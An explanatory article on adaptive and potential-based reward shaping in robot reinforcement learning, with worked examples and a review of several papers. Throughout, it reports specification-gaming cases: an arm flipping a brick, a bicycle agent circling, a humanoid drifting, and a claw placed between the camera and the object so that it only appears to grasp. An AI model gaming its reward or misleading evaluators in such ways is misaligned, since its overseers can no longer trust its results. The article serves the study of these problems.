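# Adaptive reward design for complex robotic tasks: tuning rewards during training and its effect on specification gaming

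## What does a reward function do in robot learning, and how can it be gamed?

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each thing a robot does. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, the robot learns what the designer wants only from those numbers. Most designers write the reward function before training starts and don't change it until training ends. If the robot then behaves badly, they edit the reward function and train again. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that this routine is jokingly called "graduate student descent". Adaptive reward design is a group of methods that change the reward function during training instead, usually with an algorithm.

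Changing the reward during training is most appealing for tasks with several stages, such as grasping a part and then fitting it, where a reward that helps early on can get in the way later. But robots often find ways to collect reward without doing the job, and it is not obvious whether changing the reward during training fixes this or makes it worse.

### The training loop

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated commercial robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm has six joints and its gripper has three fingers. Every 50 milliseconds the learner receives the *state*: the angles and speeds of all nine joints, the position and orientation of both bricks, and the distance from each brick to the point where the fingertips would meet. The learner returns an *action*,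 nine numbers that set the joint velocities. The simulator then advances one step, and the reward function scores the result. After 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds, the *episode* ends and the arm starts again from a new random pose.

The rule that turns states into actions is the *policy*, here a neural network. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected *return*, the sum of rewards over an episode with later rewards discounted:

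J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here π is the policy, E is the average over many episodes, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor below 1.

When a robot arm has just closed its fingers on a brick, the return that will follow is still unknown, so a second network, the *critic*, learns to predict it. Its output Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Popov and colleagues trained the critic by pulling Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), the reward just received plus the critic's discounted estimate for the next state s′. They then nudged the policy towards actions with higher Q-values.

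Both networks trained on data from a *replay buffer*, a store of past transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Reusing old transitions greatly reduces the amount of new experience needed. On the sub-task of stacking a brick already in the gripper, one network update per step produced no apparent progress after a million steps, while 40 updates per step produced the first successful policies after about 200,000. The buffer also complicates changing the reward during training, because the old transitions still contain the old reward values.

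### Why success alone teaches slowly

The reward that matches this task most closely is 1 when the bricks are stacked and 0 otherwise. With that reward, the arm never learned the full task from its ordinary starting positions. Random movement hardly ever produces a grasp followed by a stack, so almost every episode returned zero and the critic had no differences in reward to learn from.

Popov and colleagues therefore added partial rewards of 0.125 for bringing the fingers close to the first brick and 0.25 for lifting that brick at least 3 cm above the table, while keeping 1.0 for the finished stack. With only the lifting reward added, the arm was slow to learn to grasp. Adding the reaching reward made it learn to grasp much sooner, but it got no further. It learned to stack only after they also added terms that rose smoothly as the fingers neared the brick and as the lifted brick neared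 its destination.

Robots also need intermediate rewards when the final reward is far away in time. The reward in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) includes a term for coming to a complete rest in a final zone. With the discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1%. The designers therefore added a reward for forward speed, which gives the robot feedback along the whole trail.

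Helper terms like these are called *auxiliary rewards*, and adding them to speed up learning is called *reward shaping*. In another approach, Popov and colleagues started episodes at points along the path of an already trained controller, and the success-only reward was then enough. This requires a controller or a human demonstrator who can already do at least part of the task, so a designer who has neither will usually turn to shaping.

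### How the reward goes wrong

The lifting bonus is based on the assumption that a brick 3 cm above the table must be in the gripper. While designing the reward, Popov and colleagues calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick over. According to Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) in *Specification gaming*, the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which the arm could raise by turning the brick upside down, without picking it up or stacking it.

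In some runs the arm grasped the brick but did not stack it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. With the values given above, holding the brick for 100 steps earns 25 units before discounting, while keeping the bricks stacked for 100 steps earns 100. Stacking is therefore the better policy under that reward, but the learner fails to find it because it would have to lose reward for a short time first. This failure looks similar to the flipped brick but has a different cause, since in that case the reward itself favoured the wrong behaviour.

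Krakovna and colleagues define *specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Many researchers call it reward hacking. A more exact version needs two reward functions. The *training reward* R is the one the learner receives. The *intended reward* R* would express exactly what the designer wants, and the learner does not have it. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, apply the idea to a single change of policy, from π to π′. The change is reward hacking if

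J_R(π′) > J_R(π) and J_R*(π′) < J_R*(π),

so that return under the training reward rises while return under the intended reward falls. An earlier definition, by Skalse and colleagues, concerns pairs of reward functions and whether one of them is open to this at all. The version for policy updates suits adaptive rewards better, because it can be applied at each point in training.

The definition is also rather strict, because it requires the intended return to fall. Suppose the intended reward is 1 for a stack and 0 for anything else. If an arm that has never stacked a brick learns to flip one instead, its intended return stays at zero, yet this is clearly gaming in Krakovna's sense. An experimenter who looks only for falling success rates will miss robots that start gaming the reward before they ever complete the task.

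In the oldest well-known robot case, described in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. As Bahrpeyma (2026) retells it in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, an auxiliary reward for progress led the agent to ride in circles, repeatedly collecting the reward without reaching the goal. This can happen when every metre gained towards a distant goal earns reward and lost metres carry no penalty. A circle 10 metres across then earns 10 metres' worth of reward per lap and brings the bicycle back to where it began. An equal penalty for lost ground would cancel the gain, which is roughly the idea behind potential-based shaping, a form of auxiliary reward that leaves the best policies unchanged under certain conditions.

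In these examples the flaw is in the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from across machine learning, also covers cases in which a learner breaks the intended limits of its environment. A simulated walker in Krakovna and colleagues' list used a bug in the simulator's physics to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. Changing the reward can discourage this behavior, but it doesn't fix the bug.

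### A humanoid that would not stand still

Reward gaming in current robot work is often less dramatic than flipping a brick, and harder to spot. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to walk at commanded speeds, but it crept forward when commanded to stand still.

The drift came from the shape of one reward term. A common way to reward speed tracking is exp(−e²/σ²), where e is the difference between the commanded and the actual speed and σ sets the tolerance. This curve is flat at its top, where the error is zero. With σ = 0.5, a robot told to stand still that drifts at 0.2 metres per second still receives 85% of the maximum reward, and for smaller drifts the loss shrinks with the square of the speed. Any benefit of drifting that grows in direct proportion to speed will therefore outweigh the loss when the drift is small enough. Bora suggests that one such benefit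 may be that a slight forward step is easier to balance than standing. Adding a penalty proportional to speed, applied only when the command is zero, cut the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

For rough ground, Bora had also removed the same robot's penalty on waist rotation, following settings made for a different robot, and no other reward term covered the waist. The waist turned to its 45-degree limit and stayed there for every step of the test. Even so, the logged statistics looked better than those of the corrected policy, with a higher reward (27.4 against 25.7) and fewer falls (2.8% of cases against 5.3%). The two reward totals are not strictly comparable, since the correction brought the waist back into the sum. Standard advice, given for instance in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to log real task metrics separately from the training reward.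 The fall rate is such a metric, but it was also better for the faulty policy.

This is one author's account of one robot, which was trained in one continuing line of training on a laptop graphics card and never built. It is useful because it traces each fault to a particular reward term and reports what happened when that term changed.

### Tuning a reward online

A person made Bora's corrections by watching the robot and then editing the reward. Tuning a reward *online* means making such revisions after learning has begun, using information from the training itself. The robot need not learn on real hardware. Randløv and Alstrøm's abstract uses "online" differently, to describe a policy that learns while it acts, which is possible with a fixed reward. Online tuning is harder to separate from the older practice of training, editing the reward and training again, because some methods start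 each new round from the previous policy instead of from scratch.

A reward can appear to change during training in ways that are easy to confuse, and Bahrpeyma separates them.

A designer may keep the task reward and add a term that changes over time. After k revisions the robot trains on

R′ₖ = R + F_θₖ,

where R is the task reward, F the added term and θₖ the current settings of that term, for instance the size of a lifting bonus. The original objective is still present in the sum.

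The designer may also replace the reward altogether with a learned model or a newly written program, and keep revising it. The robot is then trained on the original objective only to the extent that the substitute captures it. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which a reward model learned from people's choices between pairs of video clips. A robot claw that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers had to add visual depth cues before people could judge the clips properly.

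A reward can also change without anyone revising the rule that produces it. The brick arm's reward jumps when the brick leaves the table because the state has changed, but the rule stays the same throughout training. The same holds for a reward that depends on which stage of a plan the robot has reached, provided that the stage counts as part of the state. A simple test is to score the same transition early and late in training, keeping everything the rule depends on the same. If the two scores differ, the rule has been revised. The distinction matters for theory as well as for terminology, since a fixed rule on a larger state is ordinary reinforcement learning and the usual results apply to it.

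### The update rule and the measure behind it

Both genuine kinds of revision need an *update rule*, a procedure that decides when and how the reward changes. Bahrpeyma writes it as θₖ₊₁ = U(θₖ, Iₖ₊₁), where the new settings θₖ₊₁ depend on the old settings θₖ and the information now available, Iₖ₊₁, which might include stored experience, the current policy or human feedback. For the brick arm, a rule could halve the lifting bonus whenever the arm grasps the brick in nine episodes out of ten but stacks it in fewer than one in ten.

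Methods that revise the reward during training also need a *reference criterion*, a fixed measure of whether a revision helped. The return under the training reward can't be that measure, because doubling every reward term doubles the return without changing the robot's behaviour. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* traces the distinction between the reward an agent learns to maximise and the "fitness" by which the designer judges that reward to Singh and colleagues in 2009. For example, a grasping reward may combine the gripper's distance from the object, its contact with the object and the object's height, while the designer cares how reliably the trained robot picks the object up. On this view, the best reward is the one whose trained policy has the highest expected fitness, and it need not resemble the fitness measure. If a revision only adds a term, the unchanged task reward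 can act as the criterion, but if it replaces the reward, the criterion has to come from outside, such as a success rate or a human judgement.

The benchmark scores used to judge reward functions can also be gamed. *A Bird's-Eye View* compares systems in which a language model writes and revises reward code, and it scores the resulting robots on standard benchmarks. On two tasks in which a simulated humanoid must walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but human raters judged all nine unnatural, and some flailed wildly. There were only two raters, both of whom also wrote the paper, and an unnatural gait can still be walking. Two hand-written policies are clearer examples of gaming because they earned comparable scores without walking, one by hopping while facing backwards and the other by rocking in place. In another task, a simulated assistive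 arm scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

Whether online tuning works therefore depends partly on whether a robot with a revised reward does better on the criterion, for the same amount of training, than a robot whose designer chose a sensible reward and left it alone. Its effect on gaming is a separate question. An update rule may remove a loophole like the bicycle's circle, but it may also open a new one, or push the robot towards behaviour that the criterion fails to measure. It is also unclear how far the evidence generalises, since the results for the brick arm, the bicycle and the humanoids all come from simulators, and mostly from one task or a handful of tasks at a time.

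## Can a reward change during training without changing which behaviour is best?

Potential-based reward shaping prevents loops like the bicycle's by subtracting the bonus for any progress that the robot later undoes. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), the *potential*, such as the height of a brick or the negative of the distance to a goal. At each step, the robot receives the change in potential on top of the task reward. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that adding such a bonus does not change which policies are best, a property called *policy invariance*.

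Their proof assumes that the scores never change. Adaptive methods revise them while the robot learns, sometimes after every episode, and whether the result still holds depends on details of how the changes are tracked.

### Why the bonus cancels

When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives the task reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor that the learner already uses. Take two positions, A and B, with γ = 0.9, Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 1. Moving from A to B earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Moving back earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, but this comes one step later, so it counts for −0.9. The round trip earns nothing, however often the robot repeats it.

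Longer paths cancel in the same way. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The robot gains γΦ(s₁) on reaching s₁ and loses γΦ(s₁) on leaving it, and likewise for every later state. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps, all that remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the task never ends and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. The robot has no influence over its starting state, so the bonus shifts the return of every policy by the same amount:

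J_R+F(π) = J_R(π) − E[Φ(s₀)].

Any policy change that raises the return with the bonus therefore raises the task return by the same amount. A bonus of this form can't cause reward hacking under the definition that Opryshko and colleagues apply to policy updates, as long as the task reward is the intended one.

The same argument applies from any later state. The value of an action in state s with the bonus is its value without the bonus minus Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, the ranking of the actions does not change.

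The bonus still affects learning. Bahrpeyma cites a 2003 result by Eric Wiewiora that when a learner keeps its value estimates in a table, adding the bonus has the same effect as starting the table at Φ(s) instead of zero. The potential is then a first guess about which states are good, and experience gradually corrects it. This equivalence requires the learner to choose actions by comparing their values, and it does not automatically hold for neural networks.

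### The last step of an episode

Most robot tasks end, and then the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) matters. Suppose an arm's episode ends when it stacks two bricks, for a task reward of 1, or when it hits its own frame, for a task reward of 0, and the potential function is 2 in both final states. With γ = 0.9, a crash on the first step leaves 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 in the sum. Stacking the bricks on the tenth step gives about 0.39 from the task reward and 0.70 from the leftover term, or 1.08 in total, so the arm does better by crashing at once.

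The usual remedy is to set the potential of every final state to zero. A learned potential won't be zero there unless the training code sets it. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) does this for a potential trained on a vision-language model's comparisons of camera images. It also keeps the potential of every other state below 0.9 in tasks where reaching the goal earns 1. Without such a cap, an arm at a state with potential 3 would receive 1 − 3 = −2 for reaching the goal. The best policy would still be the same in theory, but a learner would be penalised the first time it reached the goal.

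### Revising the scores

Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the result to changing potentials in 2012. They number the versions of the potential by time step, and the bonus at step k becomes

F_k(s, s′) = γΦ_{k+1}(s′) − Φ_k(s).

When the robot enters a state, it gains the score that the current scoring function gives that state. It must lose exactly that score when it leaves, even if the function has changed since.

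Suppose an update rule raises Φ(B) from 1 to 3 while the robot is travelling from A to B. On arrival the robot earns 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. On departure it loses 3, which is 2.7 after discounting, so its total for the round trip is zero. But if the program subtracts the old score of 1 on departure, the total is 2.7 − 0.9 = 1.8. If this error recurred on every lap, the robot could earn 1.8 / (1 − 0.81), or about 9.5, by circling forever, far more than a task reward of 1.

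The simplest program makes the opposite error by computing both terms with the current potential. If Φ(B) rises from 1 to 3 while the robot is standing at B, the robot has earned 0.9 for arriving but loses 2.7 for leaving. The bonus now penalises visits to B, which the update was supposed to encourage. Revising the potential only between episodes avoids the problem, because every step within an episode then uses the same version.

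### Turning advice into a potential

Scoring every state is often harder than giving simple advice, such as "move right or down" in a grid whose goal is at the bottom right. In 2015 Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn any such advice into a changing potential, and claimed that the method did not change which policy was best. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, showed that the claim was wrong.

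The 2015 method trains a second value function alongside the usual one. Call the advice H(s, a), which might be 1 for every move right or down and 0 for other moves. The learner treats −H as a reward and estimates its long-run total, Φ(s, a). Once that estimate has settled, Φ(s, a) = −H(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) on average, and rearranging gives

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = H(s, a).

The bonus therefore ends up equal to the advice itself. This should raise suspicion, since an arbitrary bonus can change which policy is best.

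The flaw comes from scoring actions as well as states. A potential that depends only on the state shifts the value of every action in that state equally, but Φ(s, a) shifts different actions by different amounts, so the robot has to add Φ(s, a) back before it compares them. Harutyunyan and colleagues had concluded that the robot should add back the initial potential, which would make the correction unnecessary if the potential started at zero. Behboudian and colleagues derived that it should add back the current potential; the initial one is correct only for the first state and action the robot visits.

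Behboudian and colleagues tested the 2015 method on a grid of four squares, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, a discount factor of 0.3 and deliberately bad advice that gave a bonus of 1 for each move away from the goal. An agent next to the goal gets 1 by entering it. Once the advice bonus has settled, stepping away and coming back over and over is worth 1 + 0.09 + 0.0081 + …, or about 1.10. The 2015 method did not converge to the best route, and more exploration didn't help. When Behboudian and colleagues added the current potential back, the agent found the best route.

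But with good advice in the same grid, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one given no advice. The advice is positive, so Φ starts at zero and becomes steadily more negative. The stored action values reflect older, less negative versions of Φ, so adding back the latest version overcorrects and lowers the values of the moves that the advice recommends.

Their repair leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q(s, a) from the task reward and Φ(s, a) from the advice, and then picks the action with the highest

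Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero, when the advice stops affecting the agent's choices. This adapts how the agent chooses actions, not its reward. The agent found the best route in the small grid even with bad advice, and good advice sped up learning in a 20-by-20 grid and when balancing a pole on a cart. However, Behboudian and colleagues tried several values of C and kept the best, which was 5 for the bad advice and 50 for the good advice in the small grid. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't choose C this way.

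Fading a bonus out can also be too cautious. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied exploration bonuses, which reward reaching unfamiliar situations, in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player rarely scores without a long run of correct moves. They compared the plain bonus with the fading method and with two conversions that add the bonus and later subtract it. These three methods preserve the best policies in theory, but none beat the plain bonus.

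Forbes and colleagues propose adjusting the bonus only where it would change which action looks best. Ng, Harada and Russell had shown that potential differences are the only bonuses that are safe in every environment, but other bonuses can be safe when more is known about the task. The new method relies on the learner's own estimates of the task reward and the bonus to come, so in practice its protection depends on how accurate those estimates are. It outperformed the plain bonus, but in the same video game rather than on a robot.

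### Does invariance survive any update?

Researchers disagree about how far Devlin and Kudenko's result extends. Müller and Kudenko write that policy invariance still holds when the potential changes over time, and conclude that they can keep improving their potential throughout training without biasing the robot towards worse policies. But Bahrpeyma argued in August 2026 that if the new scores depend on the learner itself, for instance on its critic, stored experience or current policy, the guarantee holds only for an enlarged process whose state includes those things.

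How much the state must grow depends on the update rule. If the scores follow a timetable fixed in advance, adding a clock to the state is enough. If they depend on how often the robot has visited each place, the state must include a summary of the visits. If they depend on a neural network, the state must include the network's weights, possibly millions of numbers that change at every update. Bahrpeyma accepts that this is mathematically sound but doubts that it is very useful, and argues that no one should present it as a guarantee about the original task. Bahrpeyma describes this analysis as a synthesis of earlier work and does not attribute it to Devlin and Kudenko.

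The telescoping sum partly supports each side. The source of the scores doesn't affect the sum. Whether a critic, a person or a roll of dice raised Φ(B) from 1 to 3, the terms cancel if the robot gains 3 on arrival and loses 3 on departure. This also holds from the middle of an episode. If the robot is at B while Φ(B) is 3, and the final potential is zero, its future bonuses add up to −3 whichever action it takes next. So the broader claim is right for the rewards that the robot actually receives along its path, provided that the program subtracts the same score on departure that it added on arrival.

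A changing potential causes problems when a learner has to store what it has learned, because an ordinary critic keeps one value for each state and action and doesn't record which potential was in force when it learned that value. Suppose that under the task reward alone, finishing from B is worth 1 and waiting there is worth 0.5. If the learner last updated its estimate for finishing when Φ(B) was 3, it has stored 1 − 3 = −2. If it last updated its estimate for waiting when Φ(B) was 1, it has stored 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. It will therefore choose to wait, even though every reward it received followed the rule.

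A critic that also took the version of the potential as an input could distinguish the two cases, as Bahrpeyma's enlarged state effectively does. The mistake also disappears if the potential stops changing and the robot then tries both actions often enough. But if the potential keeps changing, the telescoping sum does not ensure that an ordinary critic will correct its estimates. The claim that invariance survives any update is therefore too strong for a practical learner, although it fairly describes the rewards.

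Müller and Kudenko have some experimental support. In a simulated door-opening task, they replaced the vision-language model with a program of known accuracy and made it answer every comparison wrongly. Over 20 training runs the arm still improved on the task reward, so an entirely misleading potential did not stop it from learning. This is only one fairly simple task, but a demanding test of the potential.

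### Old rewards in the replay buffer

Mismatched scores are a particular danger for robots that learn from a replay buffer, because the buffer mixes experience from many stages of training. Suppose it stores each bonus as the robot received it. Trips from A to B made after the revision carry a bonus of 2.7, and trips from B to A made before it carry −1. If the critic learns about the outward trip mainly from new data and about the return trip mainly from old data, the loop again looks worth 2.7 − 0.9 = 1.8, even though no single trip was scored wrongly.

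Müller and Kudenko instead recompute the stored bonuses whenever the potential changes. Bahrpeyma objects that the result depends on how they do this, and that their description doesn't specify it. If a program updates only the arrival score, the bonuses no longer cancel. If it updates both the arrival and departure scores, every bonus in the buffer comes from the same potential, and the bonuses for old trips between A and B become 2.7 and −3, which cancel after discounting.

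Müller and Kudenko's formula uses a single potential for both terms, and their algorithm recomputes the whole bonus, so they probably update both terms. If so, the 1999 proof for fixed potentials applies to the reward in the buffer at any moment. This proof arguably supports their method better than the 2012 theorem they cite, because the recomputed bonuses no longer follow the order in which the robot collected them.

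Even though the best policy stays the same, the critic has to relearn its values each time the potential changes. When Φ(B) rises from 1 to 3, the correct value of every action at B falls by 2. This doesn't change the correct ranking of the actions, but a neural network may not adjust all the values at the same rate.

This is riskier when the potential comes from the critic itself, because an error in the critic then alters the reward from which the critic learns. According to Bahrpeyma, existing analyses of this feedback cover learners that use tables, and the theory that researchers usually cite does not cover neural networks trained from a replay buffer. Bahrpeyma also warns that reward normalisation, which is commonly used to rescale rewards during training, can change the size of the bonus relative to the task reward. Rescaling can also stop the bonuses from cancelling. If the program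 starts halving all rewards after the robot arrives at B but before it leaves, a round trip with Φ(B) = 1 earns 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45.

A designer can reduce these problems by holding the potential fixed for a stretch of training and clearing the buffer before the next revision, or by changing the potential slowly. Clearing the buffer discards experience that was hard to collect, and slow changes limit the mismatch without removing it. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of which option works best. Some algorithms avoid the buffer by discarding their data after each round of updates, but their critics must still adapt to a changing reward.

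### A potential learned by a reaching arm

Chen, Schomaker and Cruz (2024), in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Continuous Robotic Reaching Tasks*, trained a simulated Baxter, a two-armed robot, to bring the tip of its right arm within 10 cm of a goal. The policy controlled three of the arm's seven joints. Their update rule learns the potential from the robot's own experience. It divides the space around the arm into 10 cm cells, ranks past episodes by total reward, and labels the upper half good and the lower half bad. After each episode it draws a sample from both halves and trains a network to give each cell the score

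(N_good − N_bad) / (N_good + N_bad),

where N_good and N_bad count how often the cell appears in the good and bad episodes. A cell that appears 30 times in good episodes and 10 times in bad ones gets a score of 0.5.

Over 20 training runs of 2,000 episodes each, the arm earned more reward on average with this potential than without it. Chen and colleagues also ran trained policies on a physical Baxter and report that it moved smoothly and reached the goal quickly. Their statistical test is less convincing than it looks. Their p-value of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷⁸ is far too small to come from comparing 20 runs with 20 runs. It fits a comparison of the 2,000 points on each averaged learning curve, and those points are not independent.

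The method also departs from the theory in two ways. The first is that the bonus leaves out the discount factor and pays Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which can also be written as

[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The part in brackets is the proper potential-based bonus. The rest is an ordinary reward for being in a high-scoring state, which can change the best policy. With γ = 0.99, this extra reward is only 1% of the potential, and a round trip between cells scored 0 and 1 earns about 0.01. The arm loses at least 0.5 in task reward for each step outside the goal area, so this error is probably harmless here.

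The replay buffer departs further from the theory. It stores the latest 10,000 transitions with the bonuses originally computed for them. Episodes last at most 100 steps and the potential changes after each one, so a full buffer contains bonuses from at least 100 versions of the potential. The arm still learned, so outdated bonuses don't necessarily ruin training on a simple reaching task. But Chen and colleagues compared their method only with the same learner without shaping. A fixed potential, such as the negative of the distance to the goal, might have worked as well, so the benefit of adapting the potential remains unknown.

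### What invariance leaves open

Policy invariance keeps the best policy the same even when the task reward is mistaken. If flipping the brick is the best way to earn the task reward, it will remain the best policy under any potential. A designer who wants to remove that loophole has to change the task reward, and so no longer wants invariance with respect to the old one.

Invariance does not make learning faster either. A potential of zero everywhere satisfies the theorem but has no effect, and one that gives high values to the wrong states also satisfies it but may slow the robot's learning. Even adding a constant to the potential can affect learning. Suppose a designer adds 10 to the potential of every state except the final ones, with γ = 0.99. The reward for each ordinary step falls by 0.1, and the reward for the last step of an episode falls by 10. The discounted total falls by exactly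 10 for every policy, so the ranking is unchanged, but the learner receives a very different sequence of rewards. Bahrpeyma cites experiments from 2025, also by Müller and Kudenko, in which a constant shift of the potential measurably changed how well shaping worked with neural networks.

Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, measured the practical benefit on a more complicated robot. They trained a simulated MIT Humanoid to run and turn at commanded speeds, with its arms fixed and a policy controlling ten leg joints. A basic reward covered speed, smoothness, effort and falls. They added three shaping terms, for an upright torso, a body height of 0.6 metres and well-aligned legs. One version used these terms directly, rewarding the robot for being in a good posture, and another used them as potentials, rewarding it for improving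 its posture. A third version had only the basic reward. They trained each version ten times and compared all three by the basic reward.

The potential-based version learned slightly faster and ended slightly higher. Its results were also more consistent between runs, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 for the basic reward alone. With the basic reward alone, the robot tended to run with its legs turned inward and often failed in fast turns, and both kinds of shaping corrected this. Direct shaping kept the robot's body at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the designers' target. With potential-based shaping the height was 0.639 metres, so the target influenced the robot's gait less. The robot tracked the commanded speed most closely with direct shaping, although Jeon and colleagues found no significant difference between the two kinds of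 shaping on average.

Potential-based and direct shaping differed most clearly when the weight of each shaping term ranged from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Performance with potential-based shaping changed little over this range. With direct shaping, large weights made the robot sacrifice the basic reward to increase the shaping reward. The upright-torso term hurt performance most, because a running body naturally leans and sways.

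Jeon and colleagues also left the discount factor, γ, out of the bonus after finding training unstable with it. A possible reason is that the exact formula can penalise small improvements. If the score for an upright torso rises from 0.980 to 0.985, the bonus with γ = 0.99 is 0.99 × 0.985 − 0.980, or about −0.005. Leaving γ out makes this bonus positive but, as with the reaching arm, adds 1% of the potential as a direct reward. As they acknowledge, the humanoid's shaping was therefore not exactly policy-invariant, though it came much closer than direct shaping.

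The benchmark's potentials stayed fixed throughout training, so it doesn't test the effect of revising them. But its results are relevant to the risk that an update rule may set a weight far too high. On this robot, a tenfold error in a potential-based term did little harm, while the same error in a direct term could spoil the gait.

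## How can rewards adapt to progress through a task with several stages?

Potential-based bonuses are added to an existing task reward. When a task has several stages, that reward is hard to write, because the designer has to decide what counts as a stage, in which orders the stages may come and how much to reward each one. Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2025), in *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, derive all three from a logical formula. If the robot keeps failing to finish the task, their method raises the reward for the stage the robot can't reach.

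### Writing the task as a formula

Their worked example is a robot in a grid that must collect an orange flag and a blue flag, in either order, without touching a yellow one. They write the task in *linear temporal logic*, a logic for statements about the order of events. Besides "and", "or" and "not", it has operators such as "next", "eventually" and "until". If o, b and y stand for collecting a flag of each colour, the task is

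(¬y) U ((o ∧ ((¬y) U b)) ∨ (b ∧ ((¬y) U o))).

Here ¬ means "not", ∧ "and", ∨ "or" and U "until". The robot must stay off yellow until it has one of the two flags, and then stay off yellow until it has the other.

The formula is in the *co-safe* part of the logic, which covers tasks a robot can complete in finite time. Once the robot has both flags, nothing it does later can undo its success. "Patrol these two rooms forever" is not co-safe, because the robot would never finish.

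A standard procedure turns any co-safe formula into a *task automaton*, a finite-state machine that tracks what the robot has achieved. The automaton for the flag task has five states, or stages: no flags yet, only orange, only blue, both flags, and failure. "Both flags" is the accepting stage. The automaton enters the failure stage if the robot touches yellow too soon, and it can never leave that stage.

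The learner receives the current stage along with the robot's position, because the right direction for a robot standing between the orange and blue flags depends on which one it already has. With the stage included, ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can use the reward.

### Measuring the distance to the end

Kwon and colleagues give every stage a *distance to acceptance*, a measure they take from earlier work on robot planning. The accepting stage has distance 0. For any other stage q from which the robot can still succeed,

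d(q) = min [d(q′) + h(q, q′)],

where the minimum is over the stages q′ that can come next, and h(q, q′) is the difficulty of moving from q to q′. To find h, they divide the number of possible combinations of events by the number that would cause the move, and take the logarithm to base 2.

Three events that can each happen or not give eight combinations. When the robot has one flag, four of the eight include the missing flag, so the distance is log₂(8/4) = 1. The starting stage has distance 2. The trap's distance is the number of events times the number of stages, 3 × 5 = 15.

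These distances come entirely from the formula. The starting stage has distance 2 because two of the eight combinations include both the orange and blue flags and would complete the task at once. The robot can't do this in the grid because the flags are in different squares. The distances also don't depend on whether a flag is two steps away or twenty.

The *progression reward* pays the robot for reducing the distance:

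ρ(q, q′) = max(0, d(q) − d(q′)).

The agent gets a reward for moving from q to q′ only if the automaton has no path back to q, which prevents endless loops like the bicycle's. But this also means that a robot arm gets no reward for picking up a brick if the automaton has a stage for holding it and returns to the previous stage when the arm drops it.

### Two rewards that favour the wrong behaviour

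The robot in the example can take at most 25 steps, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. It can reach a blue flag in 10 steps, but then runs out of time before reaching the orange flag. It can also walk 16 steps to the orange flag and 4 more to another blue flag, which completes the task. Or it can walk 5 steps to the yellow flag, which ends the episode in failure.

Under the progression reward, each of the two wanted flags earns 1. Collecting only the nearer blue flag gives a discounted return of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. Finishing the task gives 0.9¹⁵ + 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.34, because both rewards come later. The policy with the highest return of the three therefore collects one flag and never finishes the task.

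The progression reward also doesn't discourage a robot from standing still, so Kwon and colleagues try a *hybrid reward* with a penalty of ηd(q) for each step that leaves the stage unchanged. They multiply the rewards for progress by 1 − η. With η = 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 per step at the start and 0.1 once the robot has a flag. Finishing now yields −1.33, but running straight into the yellow flag yields a higher reward, −0.69, because the penalties stop after four steps.

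| Reward | One flag | Both flags | Yellow flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Hybrid, η = 0.1 | −1.15 | −1.33 | −0.69 |
| Progression after one update | 0.39 | 13.85 | 0 |
| Hybrid after one update | −0.52 | 12.97 | −0.35 |

Kwon and colleagues describe the first two results as optimal policies that fall short of the best possible progress, without calling them specification gaming. But both results fit the definition given earlier, and also the stricter version of Opryshko and colleagues. Suppose the intended reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. A robot that switches from finishing the task to collecting one flag raises its return under the progression reward from 0.34 to 0.39, but its intended return falls to zero.

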